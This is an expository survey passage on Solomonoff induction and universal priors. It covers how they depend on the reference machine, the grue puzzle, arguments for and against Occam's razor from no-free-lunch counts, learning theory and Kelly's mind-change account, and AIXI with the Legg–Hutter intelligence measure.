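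If two agents' machines need 200-bit translators to run each other's programs, the agents' weights for one hypothesis can differ by a factor of up to 2^200, or about 10^60. Their odds between two hypotheses can differ by a factor of up to 2^400, since one hypothesis may be 200 bits shorter on the first machine and the other 200 bits shorter on the second.

How quickly data make up such a difference depends on the hypotheses. If one predicts each outcome with certainty and the other gives it probability one half, each trial provides one bit of evidence, so 200 trials offset a factor of 2^200. If the true rule makes the lamp follow 60% of the time and its rival is the coin rule, each trial provides 0.029 bits on average, so the agent needs about 6,900 trials. While the hypotheses make the same predictions, as the steady and reversing rules do for twenty trials, data do not reduce the difference.

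### The size of the constant

Kolmogorov doubted that there was a non-arbitrary way to choose the machine. He expected the complexities assigned by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, which would still leave the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* well defined for practical purposes. Levin wanted a smaller margin because complexity often appears in an exponent, where only differences of tens of bits are tolerable. In 1977 he proposed a specific machine and thought that some version of it might come within several tens of bits of other natural choices. According to Bauwens and colleagues, nobody seems to have used it since.

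Other proposals include a version of LISP by Chaitin and a system by John Tromp based on combinatory logic, in which a universal program takes only 425 bits. However, a very small universal program does not guarantee short translators. A translator is an interpreter for one language written in another. From the memory sizes of early home computers, Bauwens and colleagues roughly estimate that an interpreter for a language such as Pascal takes between 10,000 and 100,000 bits. Even at 10,000 bits, the weights that two languages give the same environment could differ by a factor of about 10^3,010.

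They also describe an application in which such differences would matter. Suppose someone claims that 1,000 bits came from tossing a fair coin. Every sequence of that length has probability 2^−1,000, but a sequence with a short description is evidence against the claim. They suggest multiplying the sequence's probability by 2 to the power of its complexity, to allow for the number of equally simple sequences that might have turned up. A sequence with a 900-bit description then has an effective p-value of 2^−100, which is overwhelming evidence. On a machine where that sequence's description is 100 bits longer, the value is 1, and the evidence disappears. They see no practical hope of basing a formal standard of proof for courts on any specific complexity function.

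### Choosing the weights of finite histories

The constant depends on the two machines, and Sterkenburg stresses that it matters whether the machines or the sequence is chosen first. For two given machines, the difference in complexity per symbol approaches zero as the sequence grows, but for a given sequence, one can choose two machines that make the difference as large as one likes.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. Suppose s is the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, s almost certainly has no short program, so its weight is about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine prints s on the input 0 and, when an input starts with 1, passes the rest to the ordinary machine. This second machine is universal, and it gives s a weight above one half.

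The same method can set the weights of all 2^n histories of a chosen length n at once. Suppose a table assigns these histories probabilities, which can be any fractions that add up to one. A machine first reads 20 random bits. If all of them are 0, it runs an ordinary universal machine on the rest of its input. Otherwise, it uses further random bits to draw a history from the table and prints it. The machine is universal because 20 zeros followed by any program will run that program. Yet the probability it gives to each history of length n is within one millionth of the figure in the table.

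Bauwens and colleagues prove an exact version for program lengths. If whole-number lengths are assigned to strings so that an algorithm can approximate them from above and the weights 2^−length add up to at most one, some prefix-free machine has exactly those lengths as its complexities. One can therefore start with the complexities on a familiar machine and replace any finite number of them, adding a constant to the others if necessary to keep the sum of the weights at most one. The result is still the complexity function of a universal machine.

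A computable predictor can replace the table. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* cites a lemma by Leike and Hutter that a weighted average of such a predictor and a universal prior is also a universal prior. If the universal prior's weight is 2^−200, the agent effectively follows the chosen predictor until the data favour something else by about 200 bits.

Because every prior is an Occam prior in some language, even odd expectations can count as a preference for simplicity. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to each possible first outcome, and afterwards always gives probability 2/3 to the outcome that differs from the last one. Suppose also that a code gives each sequence a length of −log₂ of its probability, rounded up. This code describes twelve strictly alternating outcomes in 8 bits and twelve identical outcomes in 19, so by this code the agent prefers simple sequences. One therefore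 has to know the machine that defines an agent's description lengths to learn what the agent's Occam prior will lead it to expect in its first thousand trials.

### Grue

The emerald puzzle in Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) is the philosophical version of this problem. Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then.

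"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied with a second invented word, "bleen", which means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before it and bleen otherwise.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* restates the puzzle in terms of programs. In Python, a program that prints endless zeros takes two lines, and one that prints ten zeros followed by endless ones takes six. A "gruesome" machine could have the second sequence as a basic instruction and need a longer program for the first. The rule that shorter programs deserve more weight favors the first sequence in Python and the second on the gruesome machine, so it cannot decide between the machines.

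No machine can give a large weight to a grue-like hypothesis for every possible date of change, because the weights add up to at most one. If all emeralds are in fact green and this hypothesis takes k bits to describe on the machine, then by the bound on mistakes the agent wrongly predicts another colour at most k times. But k may be large, and the theory does not rule out a mistake about the next emerald.

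### Looking for a natural machine

If some universal machine were the natural one, the weights would have definite values. *Realism about the external world* (2026) avoids choosing a machine by counting a statement as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. Mathematicians already treat theorems about K this way. Statements about a particular early trial usually fail this test. For example, the machines U and V disagree almost completely about trial 21 of the lamp.

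Müller tried to derive the natural machine mathematically. The machine that favours the random string s can imitate the ordinary machine with one extra bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the first. This suggests that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, so Müller considers a random walk over all universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and becomes the machine that would handle the rest of the input in the same way. The walk excludes steps to non-universal machines. If the walk had stable long-run frequencies, they would measure how natural each machine is, and one could average the universal priors using those frequencies as weights.

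The walk between machines does not settle into a stable distribution. Müller constructs a series in which the machine at position i reads i bits, returns to an ordinary machine if they are all 0, and otherwise becomes the machine at position i + 1. The chance of moving on is 1 − 2^−i, which approaches one so fast that a walk starting at the first machine has about a 29% chance of continuing along the series forever.

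A second proof shows more clearly why this fails. Renaming the outputs of every machine by the same reversible computable rule leaves the full set of universal machines unchanged. If stable frequencies existed, each string would therefore be exactly as probable as its renamed version. Such renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many strings can have the same probability only if it is zero.

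Some smaller sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but renaming the outputs of such a set produces another set that is just as natural. In Müller's example, a physicist may record the state of a gas with either the positions or the velocities of the particles first. Goodman's puzzle has the same form, with colour words exchanged after a certain date. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The proofs establish this only for methods that treat all renamings alike. They do not rule out an argument for one particular way of recording the world, though such an argument would need premises from outside the theory of computation.

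Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers a more modest test, part of which comes from Hutter. The test fixes a reference machine and accepts another machine only if short translators exist in both directions between the two. This excludes the machine built around s, but as Leike observes, it only shifts the problem to choosing the reference machine. If the reference machine is gruesome, the test would accept other gruesome machines that have short translators to and from it.

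Even with a sensible reference machine, the test may accept bad machines. One that Leike lists can lock an acting agent into a chosen policy. Imitating the reference machine on this machine may take as few as 10 extra bits. The translator for the other direction contains little more than a fixed overhead and a description of the policy, so it is short if the policy is simple.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* proposes using all universal machines at once. A hyperprior, meaning a prior over machines, gives each of them a positive weight, and the agent averages their universal priors. After observing a set of separate sequences, the agent multiplies each machine's weight by the probability that machine gave them. Suppose a gruesome machine starts with 2^200 times the weight of an ordinary one, and the ordinary machine gives the record of each new lamp eight times as much probability. Each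 lamp then shifts the ratio of their weights by three bits in the ordinary machine's favor, so the ordinary machine has the larger weight after 67 lamps. In general, the agent's total excess loss on the data is at most −log₂ of the hyperprior weight of whatever machine generates them, so the average excess per sequence goes to zero as the number of sequences grows.

This arrangement lets an agent learn a language from experience, but it does not supply a neutral starting point. The paper proves that averages of this kind are exactly the ordinary universal priors. Universal priors are themselves averages, so averaging them gives another universal prior. Conversely, any universal prior, even one that favors grue-like hypotheses, can be written as such an average. To do this, one puts nearly all the hyperprior's weight on a slightly altered copy of the prior and spreads the rest over the other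 machines, choosing the alteration to cancel their contribution. The scheme therefore moves the arbitrary choice from the machine to the hyperprior, and it remains incomputable. Data also cannot separate two machines that have given the same probabilities to everything observed so far, so a preference for hypotheses that predict a change at some future date can survive any amount of training.

Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, questions whether the ideal language could be the one whose basic terms match nature's real divisions. Finding out which concepts match those divisions is one of the main purposes of inductive reasoning. If the correct prior already reflected them, an agent would have to do much of that reasoning before it began. New scientific theories often introduce new vocabulary, and their descriptions in the old language may be so long that the prior gives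 them less weight than their plausibility warrants. But a language that describes fairies briefly and everything else at great length would make fairies the best hypothesis, so some restriction on the language is still necessary.

Pruss suggests a language that suits human beings as communicators. For judging randomness, Bauwens and colleagues raise the related possibility of taking probabilities from a large language model, since its training data record so much human experience. People would then have to agree on the model and the data. Another approach measures length relative to the information an agent already has. These proposals narrow the choice of language, but they don't explain why a human language should give true predictions. Pruss suggests trusting human nature, a trust that would be vindicated if a good God who loves the truth created it.

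### Convergence and computable approximations

Defenders of the universal prior often reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Any two universal priors dominate each other, so they assign probability zero to the same events. Once both priors are rescaled to add up to one, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem implies that each gives probability 1 to histories on which the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero. But Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of universal predictors there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge.

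In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth accepts the value of this convergence but argues that agents cannot count on it if they use computable approximations to a universal prior. Such approximations are the standard response to the problem that no agent can compute a universal prior. By Putnam's diagonal argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. A second computable prior may give that sequence a positive probability, in which case the convergence theorem does not cover the two priors.

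In the simplest case, one agent treats every sequence as fair coin tosses. Its diagonal sequence is all zeros. Another agent divides its prior equally between fair coin tosses and the hypothesis that only zeros will ever appear. After ten zeros, the second agent gives a further zero a probability of 99.95%, and the first still gives it 50%. As the zeros continue, the second agent's probability that they will continue forever approaches one while the first agent's remains zero, so more shared data increases their disagreement. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another excludes, it must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement.

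One could accept only approximations that exclude the same sequences. These would converge, but they would all rule out certain computable patterns in advance, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was meant to avoid. Finding a natural machine would not be enough either, because two methods of approximating the same universal prior can exclude different sequences.

A defender might answer that the agent uses the approximations only to estimate its real probabilities, which are those of the universal prior. Neth accepts that this would escape the dilemma if an agent could have an incomputable prior. But any physical agent seems able to represent and act on only computable probabilities, and it is unclear what would make incomputable ones the agent's own.

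The argument removes the guarantee that approximations will agree, but leaves open how often they diverge in practice. If two computable priors both give the true environment a positive weight, their forecasts still converge to the true probabilities, and so to each other. But that condition is a substantive assumption about the world. Subjective Bayesians can accept this because they regard a prior as expressing an agent's own assumptions. Neth directs the dilemma at those who present the universal prior as objective.

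## Arguments that short descriptions deserve more weight

An agent with a fixed description language still needs a reason to give shorter descriptions more weight. Observations alone cannot provide one, because any finite set of them fits a vast number of hypotheses that predict different future observations.

### The no-free-lunch count

Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland work through a small case in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. An agent learns that the function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict its value at 0. Each of the 16 unobserved inputs could have any of 19 values, so 19^16 functions fit the data, and 19^15 of them map 0 to any given value. An agent that starts with equal weights for all functions therefore gives each possible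 value at 0 a probability of 1/19, just as it did before it saw any data. Even 18 observations would not help it predict the last value.

This is a simple instance of the no-free-lunch theorems, by which no learning method beats chance on average over all possible problems.

Most people would guess that the function is f(x) = x, which gives 0 at 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, also fits all three observations, and it gives 9 at 0. The first guess can't be justified by the size of the set it belongs to. A small set is less likely to contain a function that fits the data by accident, and there are only 361 functions of the form ax + b, but there are also only 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include the second function. Ebtekar and colleagues constructed this second set from the three observations, and it looks contrived, but an agent with no prior preference for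 straight lines has no reason to find it more contrived than the first.

An agent that gives equal weight to every possible series of solutions cannot learn to prefer straight lines from their success on earlier problems, even a thousand of them. The same count applies, because a series can be treated as a single larger function that takes the number of each problem to its solution. Each problem has 19^19 possible solutions, and after any number of solved problems, the series that fit the record are divided equally among the 19^19 possible solutions to the next one.

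An agent that learns anything must therefore begin with unequal weights that it did not get from data. The count does not show which hypotheses should have more weight.

### Weights over an infinite list

One argument for favouring short descriptions assumes little more than that the weights add up to at most one. At most a million hypotheses can then have a weight of one in a million or more, so every hypothesis with a longer description than all of these has a smaller weight. The same holds for any other threshold. Every prior over an infinite list of hypotheses therefore gives very little weight to each sufficiently long one, whatever language the descriptions are written in.

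This argument constrains only the far end of the list, so an agent can rank any finite set of hypotheses in any order. It could swap the weights of the steady and reversing lamp rules without changing the total. It could make weights rise with length up to a million bits, as long as they fell afterwards. Every theory that scientists have written down is shorter than some fixed length, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one of these theories to another. It also doesn't require each extra bit to halve the weight.

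The argument also assumes that the probability of an infinite set is the sum of the probabilities of its members. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) derives this property from rules about which bets a rational agent accepts, but only for bets whose rewards shrink towards zero along the list of possibilities. If the rewards are bounded but need not shrink towards zero, the rules also permit an agent to give every hypothesis a probability of zero and the whole list a probability of one. Such an agent would treat all hypotheses equally, but it could never learn that any of them was true, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

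### Indifference over programs

A second argument is that the weights follow from having no preference about individual bits. In the coin-toss construction, each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a program of length ℓ gets weight 2^−ℓ.

Sunehag and Hutter use this idea in a derivation from four principles about an agent's behaviour. In their setting, a hidden program on a fixed reference machine generates a sequence. The agent chooses a program as its guess and receives a reward that depends on both programs.

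- Computability: the agent's guess must be a program. The possibilities it considers are therefore programs.
- Rationality: the agent's decisions about bets must be consistent. For example, if it accepts two bets separately it must accept them together, and it must accept any bet that is certain to win. An agent that follows these rules acts as if it had probabilities for the programs.
- Indifference: before any observations, the agent's choice between programs depends only on their lengths and the rewards. Applying indifference to each successive bit then gives the weights 2^−ℓ.
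- Time consistency: a new observation does not change the agent's choice if the chosen program predicted it and the rewards are still the same. This leads to Bayes' rule.

Sunehag and Hutter note that without the third principle, the agent could have any prior. The connection between weight and length thus comes entirely from that principle, which is already stated in terms of length on a particular machine. Someone who doubts that short programs deserve more weight can reject it and still accept the other three.

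Sunehag and Hutter's own example shows how much indifference depends on the code. A closed box contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. Suppose the first binary digit of a code separates vegetables from fruit, and a second separates apples from oranges. Indifference about each digit gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and each fruit 1/4. If the code instead has one symbol for each object, indifference gives each object 1/3, and the probability that the box contains fruit rises from 1/2 to 2/3. They respond by restricting the choice to universal codes, whose weights are never less than a fixed fraction of the weights from any other computable code. That fraction can be extremely small, as the comparison of description languages showed.

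Whether an agent learns anything can also depend on which possibilities it treats as equally likely. Rathmanner and Hutter consider 1,000 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. An agent that considers all 1,001 possible totals of black balls equally likely would, if the first ten balls were black, give the next ball an 11/12 chance of being black. An agent that considers all 2^1,000 sequences of colours equally likely would give the next ball a 1/2 chance of being black whatever it had seen, as in the no-free-lunch count. It would also be almost certain from the start that about half the balls drawn would be black, because about 10^300 sequences contain exactly 500 black balls and only one contains none.

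Both agents give equal weight to alternatives that look natural. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the universal prior largely avoids this problem, because re-describing the hypotheses by a short computable rule changes their complexities only slightly and so leaves the weights approximately the same. Programs are therefore a more stable choice of alternatives than totals or sequences, but this stability is not evidence that the resulting predictions are true.

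### Matching every available rival

Optimality arguments don't depend on claims about what the world is like. Sterkenburg compares them to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that inductive reasoning will succeed, but tried to show that it succeeds whenever any method does. The regret bound for universal prediction has a similar form, since it limits how much better any rival in the class can do, whatever the data.

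That bound is the length of the rival's description, which may be very large. A weather forecaster with decades of records could do far better than a universal predictor that starts with no data. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure descriptions relative to an "information vantage point", meaning all the information an agent already has. Formally, this is a universal machine whose programs can read a store of data q. A description of the text of *Hamlet* might consist of the whole play, a compressed file, or a command that downloads it. For a reader who already has a copy, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough. Similarly, a short program with internet access can download decades of weather records or a trained language model and use it to make predictions.

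Let M_q(x) be the probability that a random program with access to q prints the data x, and let ν be a rival predictor with code p. The 2026 theorem states that

loss of M_q − loss of ν ≤ I(p : x) + constant,

where I(p : x) = log₂ [M_{p,q}(x) / M_q(x)].

Here M_{p,q} is the universal predictor with access to the rival's code p as well as q, so I(p : x) is the number of bits by which access to p would improve the universal predictor's score on the data. The proof uses domination. Once p is in the store, a short program can run it, so M_{p,q}(x) is at least a fixed fraction of ν(x). Replacing ν(x) by M_{p,q}(x) in the formula for regret then gives the theorem.

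For example, suppose a rival correctly predicts 1,000 fair coin tosses with certainty. It loses nothing, while the universal predictor almost always loses about 1,000 bits. By the theorem, the rival's code must contain about 1,000 bits of information about those tosses, perhaps as a list of the results. If the code instead contains a million random bits unrelated to the data, the older bound would allow it an advantage of a million bits, while the new bound allows hardly any.

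A second theorem limits the ways to obtain a better rival. Suppose a program of r bits writes the rival's code, with access to q and any number of random bits. On average, the code then contains at most r bits of information about the data, plus a constant. The chance that it exceeds this limit by 20 bits is below one in a million. Ebtekar and colleagues also assume that every physical process is computable. Under this assumption, a human designer is also a program working from available information, and cannot invent a predictor that does much better than M_q except by luck.

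This answers the count of functions on 19 values. A short program can settle on f(x) = x after the first observation, but to pick out the cubic rival that early, a program would need information equivalent to the other observations. On this argument, the agent should favor f(x) = x because that function is available to it, whether or not straight lines are more likely in nature. An agent that had already stored the cubic rival could refer to it almost as briefly.

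Information in the store affects an agent's predictions differently from observations in its history. An agent that has observed a long run of 0s assigns a probability close to zero to the next symbol being 1. If the same run is only in the store and the agent starts predicting a new sequence, the probability it assigns to the first symbol being 1 stays above a fixed positive level, however long the run was. This is because the agent must allow for the new sequence being unrelated to the old one.

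Like the earlier regret bound, the theorem's guarantee is only comparative, and Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that M_q may predict badly. The guarantee holds for log loss but not for the number of mistakes. A diagonal construction can produce a binary sequence on which the universal predictor's best guess is always wrong. Over 1,000 symbols, the predictor would make 1,000 mistakes, while at least one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would make at most 500, although neither rule contains any information about the sequence. No computable process with access to q can produce this sequence, and Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that anything like it would arise naturally.

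The theorem also allows other priors, since its proof works for any universal machine, with a different constant for each. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that people can agree on a basic machine that keeps the constants small and put any other languages they know in the store. That convention is reasonable, but the theorem does not require it.

### Past success, evolution and a structured world

Many defenders of Occam priors appeal to experience. Rathmanner and Hutter call the equal weights in the no-free-lunch theorems absurd as a description of the real world. After seeing only black ravens, nobody thinks a white raven is as likely as another black one. In their view, the world is full of structure that every learner has to exploit, and a general preference for simplicity lets a learner do so without specifying the kind of structure in advance.

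Micah Goldblum and colleagues developed this argument for machine learning in a 2024 paper on the no-free-lunch theorem. They argued that real datasets from many fields share low-complexity structure, and that machine-learning models are biased towards the same kind of structure. This match would explain how a single type of model can generalise across many fields.

A uniform random draw would almost never produce a simple function. Distinguishing the 19^16 functions that fit the three observations takes about 68 bits. In any prefix-free code, at most 2^38 of them, fewer than one in a billion, can have descriptions of 38 bits or fewer. If functions that simple turn up regularly, the problems people meet are not a uniform sample of all possible problems.

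The objection is that this reasoning is itself inductive. In 1990 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell explicitly proposed the assumption that a hypothesis which fits enough training examples will also fit unobserved ones. Rathmanner and Hutter report the usual criticism, which goes back to David Hume, that people believe this assumption only because it has worked so far. The count for series of problems makes the criticism precise. Past datasets show that past problems had structure, but an agent can infer that the next one will too only if its prior already favours series that continue in the same way. The policy "prefer short descriptions until the end of this year and long ones afterwards" has the same record of success as Occam's razor. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the empirical claims that Goldblum's group makes, but they ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why it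 should stay low.

Evolution may not provide a starting point outside this circle, because natural selection does not necessarily give animals a preference for simplicity before they reason. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population in which each creature computes one function on the 19 values. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures that return the same number survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the first generation contains all functions in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 gives the right answer to a new input on the fourth day, so selection has given the survivors no ability to generalise.

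Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that functions computed by simple circuits would have arisen more often when molecules combined at random, so natural selection started with a population in which these functions were already more common. Creatures that compute such functions generalise well on problems with simple solutions. This may explain why animals and people prefer simple patterns, and why the preference has served them well. It does not give an agent that doubts the preference a reason to expect future problems to have simple solutions too.

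### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg argues that universal prediction does not support Occam's razor, even if we accept all its supporters' proofs. Convergence requires only domination, and therefore only positive weights, so Sterkenburg sees no reason to attribute the predictor's success to simplicity.

This objection rests on a representation theorem about three ways of constructing universal predictors. The first feeds fair coin tosses into a universal machine, which gives the familiar weights of 2^−length. The second uses a different computable source of random bits, one that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. The third mixes all the hypotheses in Levin's class directly, with any computable positive weights. By the theorem, the three methods produce exactly the same family of predictors, given some technical conditions on the machines and on the listing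 of hypotheses.

Suppose the random bits come from a biased coin that gives 1 with probability 0.9. A program of twenty 1s has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 12%, while a program of three 0s has a probability of 0.1%, so the longer program gets about 120 times the weight of the shorter one. Yet another universal machine, fed with fair coin tosses, gives each sequence of observations exactly the same probability as this machine does with the biased coin. The same predictor thus appears to favour programs with many 1s when it is built from the biased coin, and short programs when it is built from the fair one.

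The theorem leaves some connection with simplicity, because universal predictors still favor compressible data. All members of the family agree up to constant factors, so each eventually gives a long run of 0s far more probability than a typical random sequence of the same length. But any mixture that dominates all the hypotheses in Levin's class must do this, since the class includes the hypothesis "always 0" and the mixture gives it some positive weight. The preference therefore follows from including every hypothesis and does not require a separate principle of simplicity.

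A defender can answer that the weights still affect how many errors an agent makes before its forecasts converge. But this is a reason to give more weight to the hypotheses most likely to be true, and the dispute is over whether those are the short ones. Sterkenburg concludes that the theory's practical advice amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible.

### Learning theory

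Another defence of Occam's razor comes from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner in this theory sees examples drawn independently from a fixed source and tries to find a rule that will probably classify most new examples correctly. Herrmann, in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, traces the defence to a 1987 theorem by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth.

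One argument for favoring short rules is that there are few of them, so a bad one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. A rule that misclassifies more than a tenth of new examples has a chance of less than 0.9^m of fitting m independent examples. If the learner considers N rules, the chance that any such bad rule fits all the examples is below N × 0.9^m. Fewer than 2^100 rules have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so the chance that a bad one among them fits 702 examples is below 1%. A learner that finds a rule this short that fits all 702 can therefore be fairly confident that it misclassifies at most a tenth of new examples.

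Blumer and colleagues called a learning method an Occam algorithm if it always finds a fairly short rule that fits the examples. The rule can be at most ℓ^c · m^α long, where ℓ is the length of the true rule, m is the number of examples, c is at least 1, and α is below 1. This limit grows more slowly than m, so with enough examples, the chance that an inaccurate rule fits them all by luck becomes negligible.

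Herrmann objects that the guarantee depends on how many rules the learner considers, not on how long they are. Any other set of 2^100 rules, chosen before the data arrive, gives the same guarantee. Herrmann defines an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex rules, and argues that it needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm. Herrmann also argues that, because a learner cannot know in advance that the true rule is among the ones it considers, the theorem depends on an unstated assumption that the set contains rules similar enough to the true one.

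In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that Herrmann leaves out part of the definition. The permitted length is never less than the length of the true rule, so the rules considered always include the true one, and no assumption about similarity is needed. They also argue that "Anti-Occam" algorithms are not well defined, because a rule can have infinitely many descriptions of increasing length, and then there is no most complex rule to start from.

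Keinath-Esmail and Louis nevertheless accept Herrmann's main conclusion that any sufficiently small set of rules will work if it contains the true one. Several earlier writers had observed this, and Judea Pearl, whose 1978 work was a basis for the theorem, had already written that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". Keinath-Esmail and Louis regard Occam algorithms as useful in practice because complexity cannot fall below zero, so a learner that knows nothing about the true rule can start with the simplest rules and raise the complexity limit until it reaches the true one. They add that any other quantity with discrete values and a minimum could serve in principle. Like the argument from infinite lists, their defence supports working through the rules in some order but does not show that earlier rules are more likely to be true.

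Board and Pitt proved a partial converse of the original theorem in 1990, showing that for many kinds of rules, an Occam algorithm exists whenever any efficient learning method does. Herrmann said a result of this type would be more interesting than the original theorem. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that Board and Pitt's result shows only that an Occam algorithm is available, and that other methods may learn the same rules just as well or better.

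Sterkenburg criticises the universal prior but has tried to build a better defence of Occam's razor from learning theory. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* measures the simplicity of a whole set of classification rules by its capacity, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. If the capacity is low, a rule's error rate on a large enough sample is probably close to its error rate on new examples. Someone who wants this assurance has to accept a somewhat worse fit to the data to use a simpler set of rules. The argument does not assume that the truth is simple. But an earlier paper that sets out the core argument, *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024), notes that the guarantees are relative to the chosen set. If even the best rule in the set is poor, the learner will find a rule that is nearly as good and will probably discover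 that it is poor.

Capacity can also differ greatly from description length. The rules that classify a number x by the value of sin(αx) have one adjustable quantity, α, but infinite capacity, because a suitable α can fit any labelling of an arbitrarily large set of examples. This defence therefore supports caution about flexible sets of rules, but does not imply that a rule with a shorter description deserves a higher prior weight.

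### Fewer changes of mind

The philosopher Kevin Kelly defends a preference for simple theories without claiming that they are more likely to be true. He requires a method to settle eventually on the true answer to a question, whichever of the possible answers that is. Many methods do this, including some that favor complicated answers for a very long time, so Kelly compares how often each may have to change its answer before it settles.

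Suppose the lamp either follows its switch forever or reverses once, at an unknown trial, and stays reversed. One method answers "it never reverses" until a reversal occurs, so it changes its answer at most once. A second method starts with "it reverses at trial 21". If that trial passes without a reversal, the method must eventually switch to "it never reverses", in case that is true. A later reversal would force another change, so the second method may have to change its answer at least twice.

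Swapping the words "follows" and "reverses" does not affect this comparison, so the comparison avoids part of the difficulty with "grue". But it does depend on which answers are possible. If the only candidates were the steady rule and the rule that reverses at trial 21, a method could start with either and would change its answer at most once. One could also choose a set of possible answers in which every other answer is a later departure from the reversing rule, and the better method would then start with the reversing rule.

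The advantage also concerns only the worst case. If the lamp does reverse at trial 21, the second method is right from the start and the first has to change its answer. Kelly's account gives an inquirer a reason to state the simple answer first, but not to consider it more probable. An agent that must act before trial 21 needs a probability that the lamp will follow its switch, and it can't get one from the number of times it might later change its mind.

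## Proofs about agents that act

Unlike a pure predictor, an agent that acts chooses part of what it will observe. The guarantees on its forecasts still hold for the actions it takes, but its decisions also depend on what would happen if it acted differently, and it may never get evidence to test its prior about those alternatives.

### AIXI and the intelligence measure

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as an idealised agent for any computable environment. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It starts from the universal prior over environments and chooses its actions to maximise expected future reward.

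The definition needs a measure of how well a policy does, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. The value of policy π in environment ν is

V(π, ν) = E[ Σ γₖ · rₖ ] / Σ γₖ,

where rₖ is the reward at step k, E is the average over the histories that π and ν produce together, and the discounts γₖ determine how much each step counts. Dividing by the sum of the discounts keeps every value between 0 and 1. AIXI follows a policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. After a history h, the value of a policy in ξ is the average of its values in all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior weights.

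Suppose the lamp agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is lit. After eight trials in which the lamp followed its switch, setting the switch up has a 99.2% chance of a reward and setting it down has a 0.8% chance, so the agent sets it up. Under the same plan, if the lamp fails to follow the switch at trial 21, the agent favors the reversing rule and sets the switch down from then on. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) describes the design as Solomonoff's prior combined with Richard Bellman's equation for planning under known probabilities.

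Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a measure of intelligence from the same parts. They started from an informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formalised it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ).

The sum is over all computable environments μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1, a condition that replaces discounting. A chess computer scores low because chess is a single environment and takes many bits to describe. A program that only records which action has earned the most reward after each observation scores higher because it earns some reward in many simple environments.

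Equal weights are impossible for an infinite list of environments, but Legg and Hutter also weighted by complexity because they wanted their measure to reward agents for using Occam's razor, as intelligence tests already do. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10 under the rule 2k and with 58 under the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, but testers accept only 10. In another example, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one for which the player says yes. By round 13, an intelligent player says yes without hesitation, and the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might have said no and survived. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, so they needed weights under which agents that use Occam's razor earn more reward on average.

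They also considered weighting environments by difficulty, but rejected the idea. A complex environment can still be easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Occam's razor ranks hypotheses by the complexity of the whole environment, not the complexity of a good policy for it, and the measure weights environments in the same way.

Υ(π) is the value of agent π in a universal mixture, so AIXI has the highest possible score by construction if it uses the same weights as the measure. Hutter wrote that one could therefore call AIXI the most intelligent agent. Legg and Hutter conceded that a different reference machine can change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

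### Learning only along the agent's own path

In the lamp example, every action is informative. Whether the agent sets the switch up or down, it sees whether the lamp follows, and either setting tests all three rules equally well. In many other environments, some actions give the agent little or no information about which hypothesis is true.

Suppose the lamp now lights on 60% of trials regardless of the switch, and there is also a button that the agent has never pressed. One hypothesis says that pressing the button keeps the lamp lit forever, and another says that it breaks the lamp for good. If the two have equal weight, the expected reward per trial is 0.5 for pressing the button and 0.6 for leaving it alone, so the agent leaves it alone. The hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the button isn't pressed, so their weights stay equal however long the agent waits. If the first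 hypothesis is true, the agent loses 0.4 reward per trial forever, even though its forecasts of its own rewards are exactly right.

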